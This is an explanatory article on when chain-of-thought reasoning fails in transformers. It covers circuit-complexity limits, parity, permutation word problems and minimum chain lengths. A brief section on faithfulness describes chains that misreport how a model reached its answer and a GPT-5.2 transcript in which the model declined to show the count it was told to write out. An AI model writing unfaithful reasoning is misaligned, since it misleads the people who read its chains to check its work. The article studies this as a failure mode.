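# When chain-of-thought reasoning fails: theoretical and measured limits in transformers and in-context learning

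## Chain-of-thought prompting and four ways it can fail

Chain-of-thought prompting has a large language model write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought or chain, before it answers. In direct answering, the model gives its answer straight away. Chains became common practice after they sharply raised accuracy on arithmetic and symbolic puzzles in 2021 and 2022, and since 2024 developers have routinely trained models to write long ones. Chains can still fail in four ways. A task may need a longer chain than the model is allowed to write, the model may not find the steps that would work, it may do better with no steps at all, or the chain may misstate how the model reached a correct answer.

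### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Most large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. *Beyond the Prompt in Large Language Models* (Jiao, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gives a standard definition of the transformer. The network turns each token into a vector, or list of numbers, and adds a second vector that marks the token's position. These vectors pass through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer and a feed-forward layer. The attention layer's units, called heads, carry information from earlier positions to later ones. The feed-forward layer transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last block, the network turns the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

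A forward pass is one run through all the blocks, and it yields one new token. The software either picks the most probable token ("greedy decoding") or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It then adds the token to the end of the text and runs the network again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end.

A transformer uses the same number of blocks for every question, so a model that has to answer with its next token gets no more layers of computation for a hard question than for an easy one. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Show Your Work* that this partly explains why large models did badly at long calculations. (How much one forward pass can compute is a question for circuit theory.) A chain of thought loosens the restriction because each token in it adds another forward pass, and later passes can use the tokens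 that earlier ones produced.

A model's output depends on its weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and on the prompt, the text it receives. In-context learning means working out a task from examples in the prompt without changing the weights. Each example, called a demonstration, pairs an input with its output and may include the steps between them. Given "cat: gato, dog: perro, house:", a capable model will continue with "casa", even though the prompt contains no instruction to translate into Spanish. Jiao and colleagues treat this as a matter of ambiguity. A short prompt fits many possible tasks, and demonstrations can shift the probability towards the intended one.

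### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues trained models further to write out intermediate steps, which they called a scratchpad. To add 29 and 57, the training text recorded that 9 + 7 leaves a 6 and carries 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 makes 8, and only then gave 86. After training on numbers of up to eight digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely on nine and ten digits, while models with one improved steadily with size. A model with 137 billion weights evaluated 8.8% of polynomials correctly when its four demonstrations left out the working, and 20.1% when they included it. But the scratchpad lowered accuracy when training data was limited. With only 374 human-written Python tasks to train on, a model that predicted a program's output directly got 10% right, while one that first wrote out the program's execution line by line got 5%. With more training data, the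 model that wrote out the execution did better.

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) put reasoning steps into the demonstrations instead of training models to produce them. Each demonstration gave a question, the steps and the answer, whereas an ordinary one gives only the question and answer. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the demonstration works through 2 × 3 = 6 and 5 + 6 = 11 before it states the answer, 11. For most of the arithmetic tests, the method consisted of eight such demonstrations, written by hand. On GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems, accuracy more than doubled for the largest GPT and PaLM models, from OpenAI and Google. Models well below about 100 billion weights did not improve. They wrote fluent but illogical chains and often scored lower than with ordinary demonstrations.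 Wei and colleagues also had models write a row of dots in place of the steps, or write the steps after the answer. Neither did much better than direct answering, so the gain did not come from extra tokens alone or from a reminder of relevant knowledge.

Chain-of-thought prompting can work without demonstrations. In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) followed each question with "Let's think step by step", let the model write a response, and then used a second prompt to extract the answer. On GSM8K, a single OpenAI model scored 10.4% when it answered directly with no demonstrations, and 15.6% with eight demonstrations that had no reasoning steps. Adding "Let's think step by step" with no demonstrations raised the score to 40.7%, while eight demonstrations with reasoning steps raised it to 48.7%. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge,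 adding the same phrase lowered accuracy from 68.8% to 64.6%.

The request to reason step by step can also follow demonstrations that contain no steps. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this combination, which Kojima and colleagues had not studied. Each prompt gives input-output pairs that follow an unstated rule, and the model must write out its reasoning before applying the rule to a new input. The model therefore has to work out both the rule and the reasoning steps itself. On average, direct answers were more accurate.

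Reasoning models came later, and OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 are the best-known early examples. Their developers used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training makes the kinds of output that earn a reward more likely. In the simplest version, the reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the chain. The resulting model writes a long chain without demonstrations or a special request. Zheng and colleagues had to exclude o1 and DeepSeek-R1 from their main comparison because neither model supports direct answering.

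| Set-up | What the prompt contains | Where the method comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Worked demonstrations (Wei and colleagues) | Inputs, steps and outputs | The person who wrote the demonstrations |
| Bare request over input–output pairs (Zheng and colleagues) | Inputs and outputs, with a request to reason first | The model, which must infer it from the pairs |
| Reasoning model | The question is enough | Earlier training |

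People use "chain of thought" for all these cases, but a finding about one may not hold for another. For example, a model's ability to follow steps it has been shown is weak evidence that it can discover them on its own.

### Direct and chain-of-thought answering in symbols

Let x be the question and y an answer to it. Let D be the set of demonstrations in the prompt, which may be empty, and c a chain. The expression p(a | b) stands for the probability that the model writes a when the text before it is b. Direct answering then has the probability

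p(y | x, D)

and answering by way of a chain has the probability

p(c | x, D) · p(y | c, x, D).

The left-hand factor is the chance that the model writes this chain when it sees the question and the demonstrations. The right-hand factor is the chance that it then answers y, once the chain is part of its input. Zheng and colleagues use the same two expressions but also condition every term on the instructions. In their experiments, D is identical in both expressions.

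Many different chains can end in the same answer, so the total probability of reaching y through a chain is the sum of the product over all possible c. This sum differs from p(y | x, D) because the two expressions describe different events. The sum covers answers that follow a chain, under instructions to reason, while p(y | x, D) covers answers that immediately follow the question, under instructions to answer directly. Either can be larger, so using a chain can raise or lower the probability of y. In ordinary use, the model writes only one chain, and its answer depends on that chain, whether good or bad.

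### Parity

*Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (Amiri, Huang and colleagues, 2025) defines parity as the task of deciding whether the number of ones in a string of zeros and ones is even or odd. The answer is 1 for odd and 0 for even. The string 11000 contains two ones, so its parity is 0. Changing any bit changes the answer, so a method that overlooks even one bit will fail on some strings.

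An easy chain for parity goes through the string from the left and records the parity so far after each bit. For 11000, the chain is 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the last entry is the answer. Each entry depends only on the previous entry and one new bit.

The early experiments included a parity problem. Wei and colleagues asked models whether a coin that starts heads up is still heads up after some people flip it and others do not, which depends on whether the number of flips is odd or even. The largest PaLM model solved this almost perfectly with worked demonstrations. Without a chain of thought, it succeeded only when the test had no more people than the demonstrations. In Kojima and colleagues' four-person version, the bare request to reason step by step raised accuracy from 53.8%, close to guessing, to 87.8%.

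Much stronger models still fail on short strings. Sato (2026), in *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five*, tested GPT-5.2 on every string in order of length. It was right on all strings of up to four bits but wrongly answered 1 for 11000. The model seems to have answered directly, since Sato treats the version that writes a chain separately. The test also used one fixed prompt, and Sato's multiplication tests on other models show that rewording a prompt can change where the first failure occurs.

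### Four failures on the same string

A wrong answer on 11000 could have several causes, and a right one can hide a fault too.

*No chain of the permitted length could solve the task.* This claim concerns all strings of a given length, because a model that always writes 0 gets the parity of 11000 right. A tiny model that must answer without a chain can fail even on short strings. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention layer with k heads can compute the parity of k bits but not of k + 1, so four heads are too few for five-bit strings, regardless of training. Real models have many layers, and for them the limit matters on longer inputs. In the idealised transformer that Amiri and colleagues study, where each head attends to exactly one position, any chain for parity must grow in proportion to the length of the string. A fixed token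 limit will therefore be too small beyond some string length, and only a larger limit or a different kind of model would help.

*A suitable chain exists, but the model does not produce it.* In the symbols above, p(c | x, D) is small for the chains that would work. Training may be the cause. Amiri and colleagues note that certain transformers can represent parity without a chain, but that in practice transformers fail to learn it on long strings unless their training includes the intermediate parities. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) gives a favourable theoretical bound on learning parity with a chain and a much less favourable one on learning it without.

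The prompt may also be at fault. Suppose it shows that 10 gives 1, 011 gives 0 and 11100 gives 1, and then asks about 11000. Both parity and the rule "copy the first bit" fit all three demonstrations. A model that infers the first-bit rule can write a neat chain, apply the rule without error and answer 1, although the correct parity is 0. Including the running parities in the demonstrations (0, 1, 0 for 011) would have ruled out this mistake.

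*The chain makes the answer worse than a direct one.* A model could memorize the parity of all 32 five-bit strings and answer directly without error. If the same model instead writes out running parities, with an independent 2% chance of a slip at each entry, its final answer will be wrong about 9% of the time, because a slip carries through to the end unless another cancels it. The numbers are invented, but such slips do occur. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) prints chains that GPT-5.2 wrote for majority, the related task of deciding whether a string has more ones than zeros. In one, on 25 bits, the chain gives a count of 13 ones and ends with the wrong answer that ones are in the majority. This transcript alone doesn't show that the chain did harm, because the direct answer might also have been wrong. To establish harm, researchers have to run the same model on the same questions with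 and without the chain.

*The answer is right, but the chain misreports how the model reached it.* A model that has memorised the short strings could write 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 and then answer 0 from memory, without using the written parities. It could also write that 11000 contains four ones, which is false, and still correctly conclude that the count is even. A grader who checks only the final answer will pass both. Both chains lack faithfulness, which is the degree to which a chain reports the factors that produced the answer.

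Correct steps are not enough to establish that a model used them to reach its answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 chains behind correct GSM8K answers and found that 48 were sound and the other two reached the right answer by coincidence. They were checking whether the steps were valid, and the first of the two parity chains above would also have passed that check. Sometimes the model writes down few steps to check. In one GPT-5.2 transcript on the majority task, the model was told to count bit by bit but declined to show its count, and it still answered correctly.

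## What one forward pass can compute, and which tasks need steps

A task needs a chain of thought when no single forward pass can solve it. Researchers identify such tasks by comparing transformers with Boolean circuits, a simpler model of computation that theorists have studied for decades. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) survey this work in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* and consider circuits a good match because a transformer, like a circuit of limited depth, processes its whole input in parallel through a fixed number of layers.

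### Three classes of circuits

A Boolean circuit is a network of gates without loops. Each gate computes one bit from the bits that feed into it, and the last gate gives the answer. A circuit's size is its number of gates, and its depth is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the answer. Gates at the same level can work at the same time, so depth measures how long the computation takes given enough hardware. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so handling all lengths requires a family of circuits, one for each length n. In the three classes below, the size grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

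**AC0** contains the tasks that constant-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can solve. Constant depth means the number of levels stays the same however long the input is. An AND or OR gate may read any number of bits. These circuits can add two n-bit numbers, but they provably cannot compute parity or majority.

**TC0** also allows majority gates, which output 1 when more than half of their inputs are 1. These gates let a circuit count, so it can compute parity in only a few levels. For each odd number k, one part of the circuit checks whether the string has exactly k ones, and a final OR gate outputs 1 if any of these checks succeeds. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists multiplication, division and sorting among the other tasks in TC0.

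**NC1** lets the depth grow with the logarithm of n, but each AND or OR gate reads only two bits. Such a circuit can combine its inputs in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. Eight inputs take 3 rounds and 1,024 inputs take 10. NC1 includes everything in TC0. Most complexity theorists believe it also includes tasks outside TC0, but nobody has proved this. Many results below depend on this conjecture, written TC0 ≠ NC1.

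A *shallow circuit* here means a circuit of constant depth and polynomial size. It may use majority gates unless the text says otherwise.

### Why one forward pass is a shallow circuit

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022) proved in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that one forward pass of a transformer stays within TC0. They assume a fixed number of layers and logarithmic precision, meaning that for an input of length n, the vector at each position has at most c log n bits, for some constant c. This is enough to store a position in the input, since 20 bits can distinguish a million positions, but not enough to store a long input in a single vector.

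The proof first deals with functions that read only a few vectors. A string of c log n bits can take only 2^(c log n) = n^c different values, so a circuit of polynomial size can store the function's output for every one of them. This lookup table takes three levels of gates, no matter how complicated the function is. The only operation in a transformer that combines many vectors is the sum over positions inside an attention head. Majority gates can add n such vectors in a constant number of levels, here called a. A transformer layer then becomes a circuit in five stages:

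1. Compute an attention score for every pair of positions, all at once (3 levels).
2. Add up the scores for each position (a levels).
3. Divide each score by that total and multiply it by the vector it belongs to (3 levels).
4. Add up the weighted vectors (a levels).
5. Apply the feed-forward transformation at every position (3 levels).

Turning the tokens and their positions into vectors takes another 3 levels at the start. A transformer with L layers therefore becomes a circuit of depth 3 + (9 + 2a)L. This depth does not depend on the input length n, so a longer input makes the circuit wider but not deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal also showed that a simple program can generate the circuit for each input length. This rules out a family of unrelated circuits with the answers to an unsolvable problem built in.

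The result holds for any weights, so no amount of training can enable a transformer to solve a task outside TC0 in one forward pass. Merrill and Sabharwal speculate that any architecture as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits. They call this the parallelism tradeoff, because the same parallelism makes training on a massive scale practical.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, point out that earlier proofs of the TC⁰ limit round a long sum only once, at the end, while real hardware rounds after every addition. They proved that the limit still holds with rounding after every addition for fixed-point numbers with logarithmic precision, but left floating-point numbers as an open problem. *Transformers in Uniform TC⁰* (2024) extends the limit to precisions too high for practical use.

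Li and colleagues also studied constant precision, where each number has the same number of bits regardless of input length. Real models use 16 or 32 bits, so this assumption is closer to practice. One forward pass then stays within AC0, because rounded addition preserves order. If one running total is at least as large as another, it remains so after both add the same number. A parity counter has to alternate between 0 and 1, which an order-preserving process cannot do. A constant-precision transformer therefore cannot compute parity in one pass on long enough strings. The proof does not rely on any unproved conjecture. With logarithmic precision, a transformer can in principle compute parity without a chain. The idealised transformers that Amiri and colleagues studied also fall within AC0, so they need a chain for parity.

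### How written tokens add depth

Merrill and Sabharwal note that their proof does not cover a model that reads its own earlier output. Each written token feeds into the next pass, so a chain of T tokens can carry a result through the L layers about T times. This works only if the tokens depend on the computation. A row of dots carries no intermediate results, which is how Li and colleagues explain why dots did little for the models Wei and colleagues tested.

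Li and colleagues proved that a constant-precision transformer with T steps can simulate any circuit with T gates. In their construction, each token of the chain is the output of one gate. The vector that marks a position also stores the type of the next gate and the location of its two inputs. Attention fetches the two values, the feed-forward layer applies the gate, and the model outputs the result as the next token. For example, if a circuit computes NOT x₁ and then computes x₂ AND the result, the input x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1 produces the chain 1, 1, and the last token is the answer.

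With a polynomial number of steps, a transformer of this kind can solve every task that polynomial-size circuits can solve, including everything an ordinary program can compute in polynomial time. Two layers are enough, according to *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025). But the position vectors in this construction contain the circuit, so each input length may need a different transformer.

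A very short chain adds nothing of this kind. Li and colleagues showed that a constant-precision transformer remains within AC0 even with a number of steps proportional to log n. Suppose each token is 0 or 1 and the chain has log₂ n tokens. There are then only n possible chains, and a shallow circuit can examine them all side by side. For each one, it checks whether the model would really have written those tokens, and it outputs the answer that follows the chain that passes. (How many steps particular tasks require is a further question.)

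Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, found the same contrast in two more familiar tasks. One is evaluating an arithmetic expression in which all numbers are remainders after division by a fixed prime. With the prime 11, a chain for (3 + 4) × 5 − 1 is 7 × 5 − 1, then 2 − 1, then 1. Each step carries out one operation and copies the rest. The other is solving a system of linear equations, where the chain eliminates one variable at a time.

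If TC0 ≠ NC1, no transformer with logarithmic precision, fixed depth and polynomial width can directly answer either the arithmetic or the equation task at every input length. With a chain of thought, five layers are enough for arithmetic and four for equations, and the width need not grow with the input. Feng and colleagues emphasise that the obstacle is arranging the operations in a constant number of levels, not the number of operations, since a transformer can do many in one pass if they can run in parallel. A direct answer is still possible in theory if the model's size can grow faster than any polynomial in the input length.

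Feng and colleagues extended the positive result to dynamic programming, which splits a problem into smaller ones and uses the results of earlier ones to solve later ones. One example is edit distance, the smallest number of changes needed to turn one string into another. A program can find it by filling in a table of the distances between longer and longer beginnings of the two strings. Feng and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of dynamic programming problems, a transformer can write out the table entries as a chain and then give the answer.

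They also proved that one forward pass cannot solve every problem in this class. Their counterexample is deciding whether a formal grammar can generate a given string. Merrill and Sabharwal derived a similar limit when the grammar is part of the input, assuming that TC0 differs from P, the class of tasks that programs can solve in polynomial time.

In Feng and colleagues' experiments on arithmetic, equations, edit distance and longest increasing subsequence, models that answered directly mostly scored below 60%. Models trained on enough chain-of-thought examples learned the full solutions and also did well on inputs longer than those in training.

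### The ceiling of a task

The impossibility results so far concern exact solutions. If a task lies outside TC0, every shallow circuit gets at least one input wrong at some lengths. Such a circuit might still get all the others right, and a user would hardly notice the error. He et al. therefore examine how accurate a shallow circuit can be on average.

They call the best such accuracy the ceiling of the task. Let x be an input drawn at random, y(x) its correct answer, and r a string of random bits that the circuit may use. For a depth d and a size exponent s, the ceiling is

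the largest value of Pr[C(x, r) = y(x)] over all circuits C with depth at most d and size at most n^s.

The definition has to fix d and s in advance because, at any single input length, a large enough circuit can store every answer. Without these bounds, the ceiling would always be 1. "The ceiling is 1/60" means that for every choice of d and s, the best accuracy is practically 1/60 once the input is long enough.

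The ceiling also applies to models that run more than once, as long as the number of runs does not grow with the input. A model that gives an answer and then revises it twice makes three passes, which together form a circuit about three times as deep as one pass, so the depth is still constant. A proof by He and colleagues covers any procedure with a constant number of stages. A chain can lift a model above the ceiling only if its length grows with the input, and the extra accuracy then depends on what the chain contains.

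He and colleagues distinguish three degrees of seriality:

- A task is *inherently serial* if no family of shallow circuits gets every input right. This is the sense in which Li and colleagues use the term.
- A task is *average-case serial* if its ceiling stays below 1 by some fixed amount, so that every shallow circuit fails on a fixed share of long inputs.
- A task is *maximally serial* if its ceiling is no better than guessing, apart from a negligible difference.

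An inherently serial task may have very few hard inputs, so a model could score close to 100% on it without chain of thought. How serial a task is also depends on the transformer's numerical precision. Parity is maximally serial for constant-precision transformers, whose best possible accuracy on random strings is practically 1/2. It is not serial at all for transformers with logarithmic precision, because a TC0 circuit can compute it.

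### Multiplying permutations

The main example from He and colleagues comes from group theory. A permutation is an instruction for rearranging objects, such as five cards in a row, A B C D E. It is even if an even number of swaps can produce it. The 60 even permutations of five objects, including the one that leaves everything in place, form the group A₅. Multiplying permutations means carrying them out one after another. The word problem of A₅ is to find the product of a list of n permutations from the group, which is the single permutation with the same overall effect.

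Suppose the list has three instructions: move the first card to third place, move the third card to the end, then swap the first two cards and also the last two. The cards go through these arrangements:

1. B C A D E
2. B C D E A
3. C B D A E

A chain that records the arrangement after each instruction solves the task, because each entry depends only on the previous entry and the next instruction. In group notation, the entries are the running products g₁, g₁g₂, g₁g₂g₃ and so on, and the last entry is the full product. Random guessing is right 1 time in 60.

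The order of the instructions matters. If the first two are swapped, the cards end up as B D A E C after two steps instead of B C D E A. Because order doesn't matter when adding numbers modulo 60, a circuit can count how often each number occurs and compute the total from the counts in a constant number of levels. Counts are not enough for A₅, but a circuit can multiply neighbouring permutations in pairs, then multiply the results in pairs, and so on. Eight permutations take three rounds. The number of rounds grows with the logarithm of n, so this method belongs to NC1.

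David Barrington proved in the 1980s that the word problem of A₅ is among the hardest tasks in NC1. A constant-depth circuit can rewrite any other NC1 task as a list of permutations whose product gives the answer. If TC0 circuits could solve the word problem, they could therefore solve everything in NC1, and TC0 would equal NC1.

This shows only that some lists must be hard. He and colleagues, who build on a 2013 theorem by Eric Miles and Emanuele Viola, also prove that random lists are hard, by a disguise that turns any list into a random one. Draw random permutations h₀, h₁, …, hₙ from A₅ and replace each gᵢ with hᵢ₋₁⁻¹gᵢhᵢ, where h⁻¹ is the permutation that undoes h. When the new list is multiplied out, each hᵢ in the middle meets its own inverse and cancels:

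(h₀⁻¹g₁h₁)(h₁⁻¹g₂h₂) ⋯ (hₙ₋₁⁻¹gₙhₙ) = h₀⁻¹(g₁g₂ ⋯ gₙ)hₙ.

Anyone who knows h₀ and hₙ can recover the original product from the new one. If a shallow circuit were correct slightly more than 1/60 of the time on random lists, a larger circuit could run it on many disguised copies of a single list at once. The larger circuit could then identify the correct product by comparing the distribution of results with a stored table of how often the smaller circuit makes each kind of error. It would still be shallow, yet it would solve every list, which contradicts the conjecture. So if the conjecture holds, then for any constant k, no shallow circuit can beat the 1/60 chance of guessing correctly by more than 1/n^k on long random lists.

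Small changes to the task affect how well a shallow circuit can do. The group S₅ contains all 120 permutations of five objects, both even and odd. A shallow circuit can count the odd permutations in the list to determine whether the product is odd or even. That leaves 60 candidates, so the circuit can do twice as well as guessing. If we keep A₅ but make nearly every list consist of instructions to do nothing, with at most three exceptions per list, a shallow circuit can solve these lists by picking out the exceptions and multiplying them.

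| Word problem | Random guess | Ceiling for long lists | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z₆₀ (addition modulo 60) | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| A₄ × Z₅ (order matters, but a shallow circuit exists) | 1/60 | 1 | Not serial |
| A₅, almost all lists with at most three real moves | Depends on the lists | Approaches 1 | Inherently serial |
| S₅, random lists | 1/120 | 1/60 | Average-case serial |
| A₅, random lists | 1/60 | 1/60 | Maximally serial |

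*Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a serial task that doesn't involve group theory. The input is a scrambled list of links that form two separate paths, such as 4→2, 6→1, 2→5 and 1→3, and the goal is to find where the path through a given point ends. From 4, the path goes to 2 and ends at 5. If TC0 ≠ NC1, no constant-depth transformer can solve this task at every length without a chain of thought.

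### Parallel tasks can still benefit from steps

A chain of thought may still help on a parallel task. A ceiling of 1 means that some shallow circuit solves the task, but a particular model may not contain that circuit, and training may never produce it.

Experiments by He and colleagues show the gap. They trained small transformers from scratch on the word problems of several groups. Some models learned to write the running products before answering, and others learned to answer in one pass. To make the one-pass task as easy as possible, the researchers trained those models on the correct running product at every position. On lists of 128 elements, the one-pass models solved Z₆₀ but scored only about 1/4 on A₄ × Z₅, where the maximum for both groups is 1. On A₄ × Z₅, they had learned to narrow the answer to four candidates with a calculation that ignores the order of the elements, and then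 guessed among the four. The models that wrote out the running products solved the task completely.

One-pass models trained only on the final answer did no better than guessing on any of the groups, even on Z₆₀ with eight elements. On parity, the same training gave 66% accuracy on eight bits and 50% on longer strings. With the running parities as targets, 15 of 18 training runs produced a one-pass model that was at least 99.7% accurate, and the other three stayed at 50%.

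Large models also needed a chain of thought on tasks that can be computed in parallel. He and colleagues turned the word problems into questions about an object with 60 possible orientations, and the prompt stated what each rotation does to each orientation. With lists of four rotations, the reasoning model Qwen3-32B scored 62% on A₅, 60% on Z₆₀ and 65% on A₄ × Z₅. Without a chain, its accuracy dropped to around guessing level on all three. The researchers had expected almost no loss of accuracy on the two parallel groups, Z₆₀ and A₄ × Z₅, when they replaced the chain with contentless filler tokens, but the loss was just as large. They conclude that the models work through the list one rotation at a time, whether or not a shortcut exists.

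Li and colleagues had already seen a milder version of this when they trained small transformers to add lists of numbers modulo 7, a task that can be done in parallel. Models with few layers could do it in one pass on lists of moderate length, but chain of thought made them much more accurate, especially on long lists.

### Conjectures, finite inputs and trained weights

Nobody has proved that TC0 ≠ NC1, so the claims about arithmetic, linear equations, S₅ and A₅ could turn out to be false. He and colleagues write in their main text that the A₅ ceiling equals the guessing rate "by a result of Miles & Viola", but they explain in their appendix that this result assumes TC0 ≠ NC1. Their own proof uses a slightly stronger assumption, that every family of shallow circuits fails on some list at *all* sufficiently large lengths. Under the usual conjecture, which guarantees failure only at infinitely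 many lengths, the A₅ limit also holds only at infinitely many lengths.

Some of the limits do not depend on the conjecture. Constant-precision transformers have been proved unable to compute parity in one pass, and *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes unconditional limits for transformers with several layers, which come from the amount of information that attention can carry. The other limits do depend on the conjecture, but no one has found a counterexample to it despite a long search. Merrill and Sabharwal propose using transformers to look for one. If a model without a chain of thought learned a task such as the A₅ word problem and generalised perfectly to harder cases, that would be evidence that TC0 and NC1 are the same.

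A more practical objection is that the theorems describe what happens as inputs grow without limit. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that real models have a maximum input length, for example 256,000 tokens. Merrill and Sabharwal accept that their result does not rule out a transformer solving hard problems at small n. Memorisation alone could be enough for some short inputs. A large model could conceivably store all of the roughly 13 million lists of four elements from A₅, but there are about 6 × 10¹⁷ lists of ten.

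Finding the length at which a particular model will fail takes experiments, because the theorems do not give it. In He and colleagues' tests on A₅, one-pass models with two layers could follow the running product for about 8 elements, those with four layers for about 30, and those with eight for about 110. The range depended on the number of layers and stayed about the same when the researchers used longer lists, which fits the theory. This evidence is not conclusive, because the same kind of model also failed on A₄ × Z₅, where depth is not the obstacle, so some of the failures on A₅ may also be failures of training. The results also come from small models built for a single task, so we cannot use them to predict where a large language model would break down.

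The upper limits apply to any trained model that meets their assumptions, because they cover all possible weights. The positive results are weaker, because Li and colleagues and Feng and colleagues construct suitable weights by hand, which does not show that training would find them. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) argues that for some purposes it will not. With a fixed vocabulary and standard positional encodings, the tasks a transformer can learn on short inputs and also solve on longer ones remain within TC0, even with a chain of thought. For a task outside TC0, such generalisation must therefore fail at infinitely many input lengths, as *On the Computational Complexity of Structural Generalization* (2026) points out.

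He and colleagues' small models do not contradict this, because the researchers trained them separately for each list length. With a chain, those models solved A₅ perfectly on lists of up to 128 elements. Qwen3-32B had no such training. With chains of up to 2,048 tokens, its accuracy on A₅ fell from 62% with four rotations to 29% with eight and 4% with sixteen, although the prompt contained everything needed for each step.

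## How many steps a chain must have

Longer chains take more compute to generate, so developers want chains that are as short as the task allows. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) shows how what a transformer can do depends on how fast its chain grows with input length. Other researchers have proved minimum chain lengths for particular tasks, mostly in simplified transformers.

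### What each chain length allows

Let n be the length of the input and t the number of tokens in the chain, which may grow with n. Merrill and Sabharwal compare the transformer with a Turing machine, the standard model of a serial computer, which reads and writes symbols on tapes one cell at a time.

A chain of t tokens is enough to simulate t steps of any Turing machine. Each token records the machine's new state, the symbols it wrote and how it moved along its tapes in one step. The chain never contains a full copy of a tape, so the transformer finds a cell's current content by attending to the latest token that records a write to that cell.

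Conversely, a Turing machine can imitate a transformer that writes t tokens, using memory for about t + log n symbols. It stores the chain, works out the next token in a small scratch space, wipes that space and continues. Another version of the imitation takes roughly n² + t² steps. Together these results give a hierarchy:

| Chain length | Enough for | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| log n | No known problem that needs it | Tasks solvable with memory of about log n |
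| n | Any task that a Turing machine solves in n steps | Tasks solvable with memory of about n and time of about n² |
| n² | Deciding whether a path of one-way links joins two points in a network | Tasks solvable in time of about n⁴ |
| Any polynomial in n | Every task in P | P |

Merrill and Sabharwal found no concrete problem for which a logarithmic chain helps, and there is reason to expect none. Li and colleagues argue that, at constant precision, a shallow circuit can check all chains this short in parallel. The same argument works with majority gates, so a logarithmic-precision transformer with a logarithmic chain over a fixed vocabulary stays inside TC0. If TC0 ≠ NC1, such a chain is too short for the A₅ word problem.

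A linear chain is long enough for the word problem, because a finite automaton can solve it. A finite automaton is a machine that reads the input once and stores only its current state, which is one of a fixed number. A parity counter has two states, and a machine that tracks a product in A₅ has 60. The transformer writes down the state after each of the n symbols and then uses one more token for the answer, for a total of n + 1.

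These positive results assume logarithmic precision and attention heads that spread their weight equally over the positions they select. They also need a small change to the architecture. Transformers rescale each vector before a layer uses it, and here the layer must be able to select part of the vector before the rescaling. Simulating a Turing machine also requires that a position cannot attend to itself. The upper limits hold with or without these changes.

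With chains of polynomial length, transformers can solve exactly the tasks in P, though Merrill and Sabharwal add that so many passes through a large model would probably be impractical. Kolaitis and Sengupta note that transformers can simulate any Turing machine if the chain has no length limit.

The hierarchy doesn't give the minimum chain length for a particular task. For example, a chain of n + 1 tokens is enough for parity, but a logarithmic-precision transformer can in principle compute parity with no chain. Most proofs of minimum lengths therefore assume a more restricted kind of attention.

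### Hard attention

An attention head gives a score to every position it can see. Real models convert the scores a₁, …, aₘ into weights with the softmax function, which gives position j the weight

exp(aⱼ) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(aₘ)).

The head then returns the weighted average of the vectors at all these positions. With hard attention, the position with the highest score gets weight 1 and every other position gets 0. A fixed rule, such as choosing the leftmost position, breaks ties. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 under softmax, but 1, 0 and 0 under hard attention.

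The difference between softmax and hard attention matters most for counting. If all scores are equal, a softmax head returns the average of its inputs. On the bits 11000 that average is 2/5, and multiplying by the length gives the number of ones. A hard-attention head returns only one of the five bits. This is why hard-attention transformers stay within AC0 in a single pass, while softmax transformers can compute majority.

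Theorists use hard attention because it allows stronger proofs. It is also the limit that softmax approaches when one score far exceeds the others. Amiri and colleagues cite studies of trained language models in which many attention heads focus on a few positions.

### Minimum lengths for four tasks

Amiri and colleagues prove lower bounds for hard-attention transformers with a fixed number of layers and heads. Everything else may grow with the input, and each input length may have its own transformer, so the bounds cover a wide range of designs. None of the bounds depends on an unproved conjecture.

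The proof for parity shows that each token in the chain can depend on only a limited number of input bits. Suppose the string has N bits and the model has L layers with H heads each.

1. Fix a few of the input bits so that each vector the model computes while reading the string depends on at most c of the bits still free. A lemma that Michael Hahn published in 2020 makes this possible with, say, 90% of the bits left free, where c does not grow with N.
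2. Take one head at the point where the model is about to write its first token. Find the position that could reach the highest attention score under any setting of the free bits, and fix at most c more bits so that it does reach that score. The head now attends to that position whatever the other bits are.
3. Do the same for every head in every layer. After at most cHL bits, the first token can no longer change.
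4. Repeat this for each later token. A chain of T tokens uses up at most cHLT bits, and the last token is the answer.

If cHLT is less than 0.9N, at least one bit is still free even though the answer can no longer change. This cannot happen for parity, because flipping any bit changes the answer. The chain must therefore have at least 0.9N/(cHL) tokens, which is a fixed fraction of N.

A head that attends to one position at a time can sometimes process a long string without many steps, because the whole input can influence which position it selects. To compute the AND of N bits, one head can attend to a zero anywhere in the string, so the model needs no chain. The proof works for parity because fixing only some of the bits never determines the answer, whereas a single zero determines AND.

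| Task | Minimum growth of the chain | A chain that works |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of N bits | N | The running parities |
| Middle bit of the product of two N-bit numbers | N | N log N tokens, which give the whole product |
| Median of N numbers | N | The lower half of the numbers in order |
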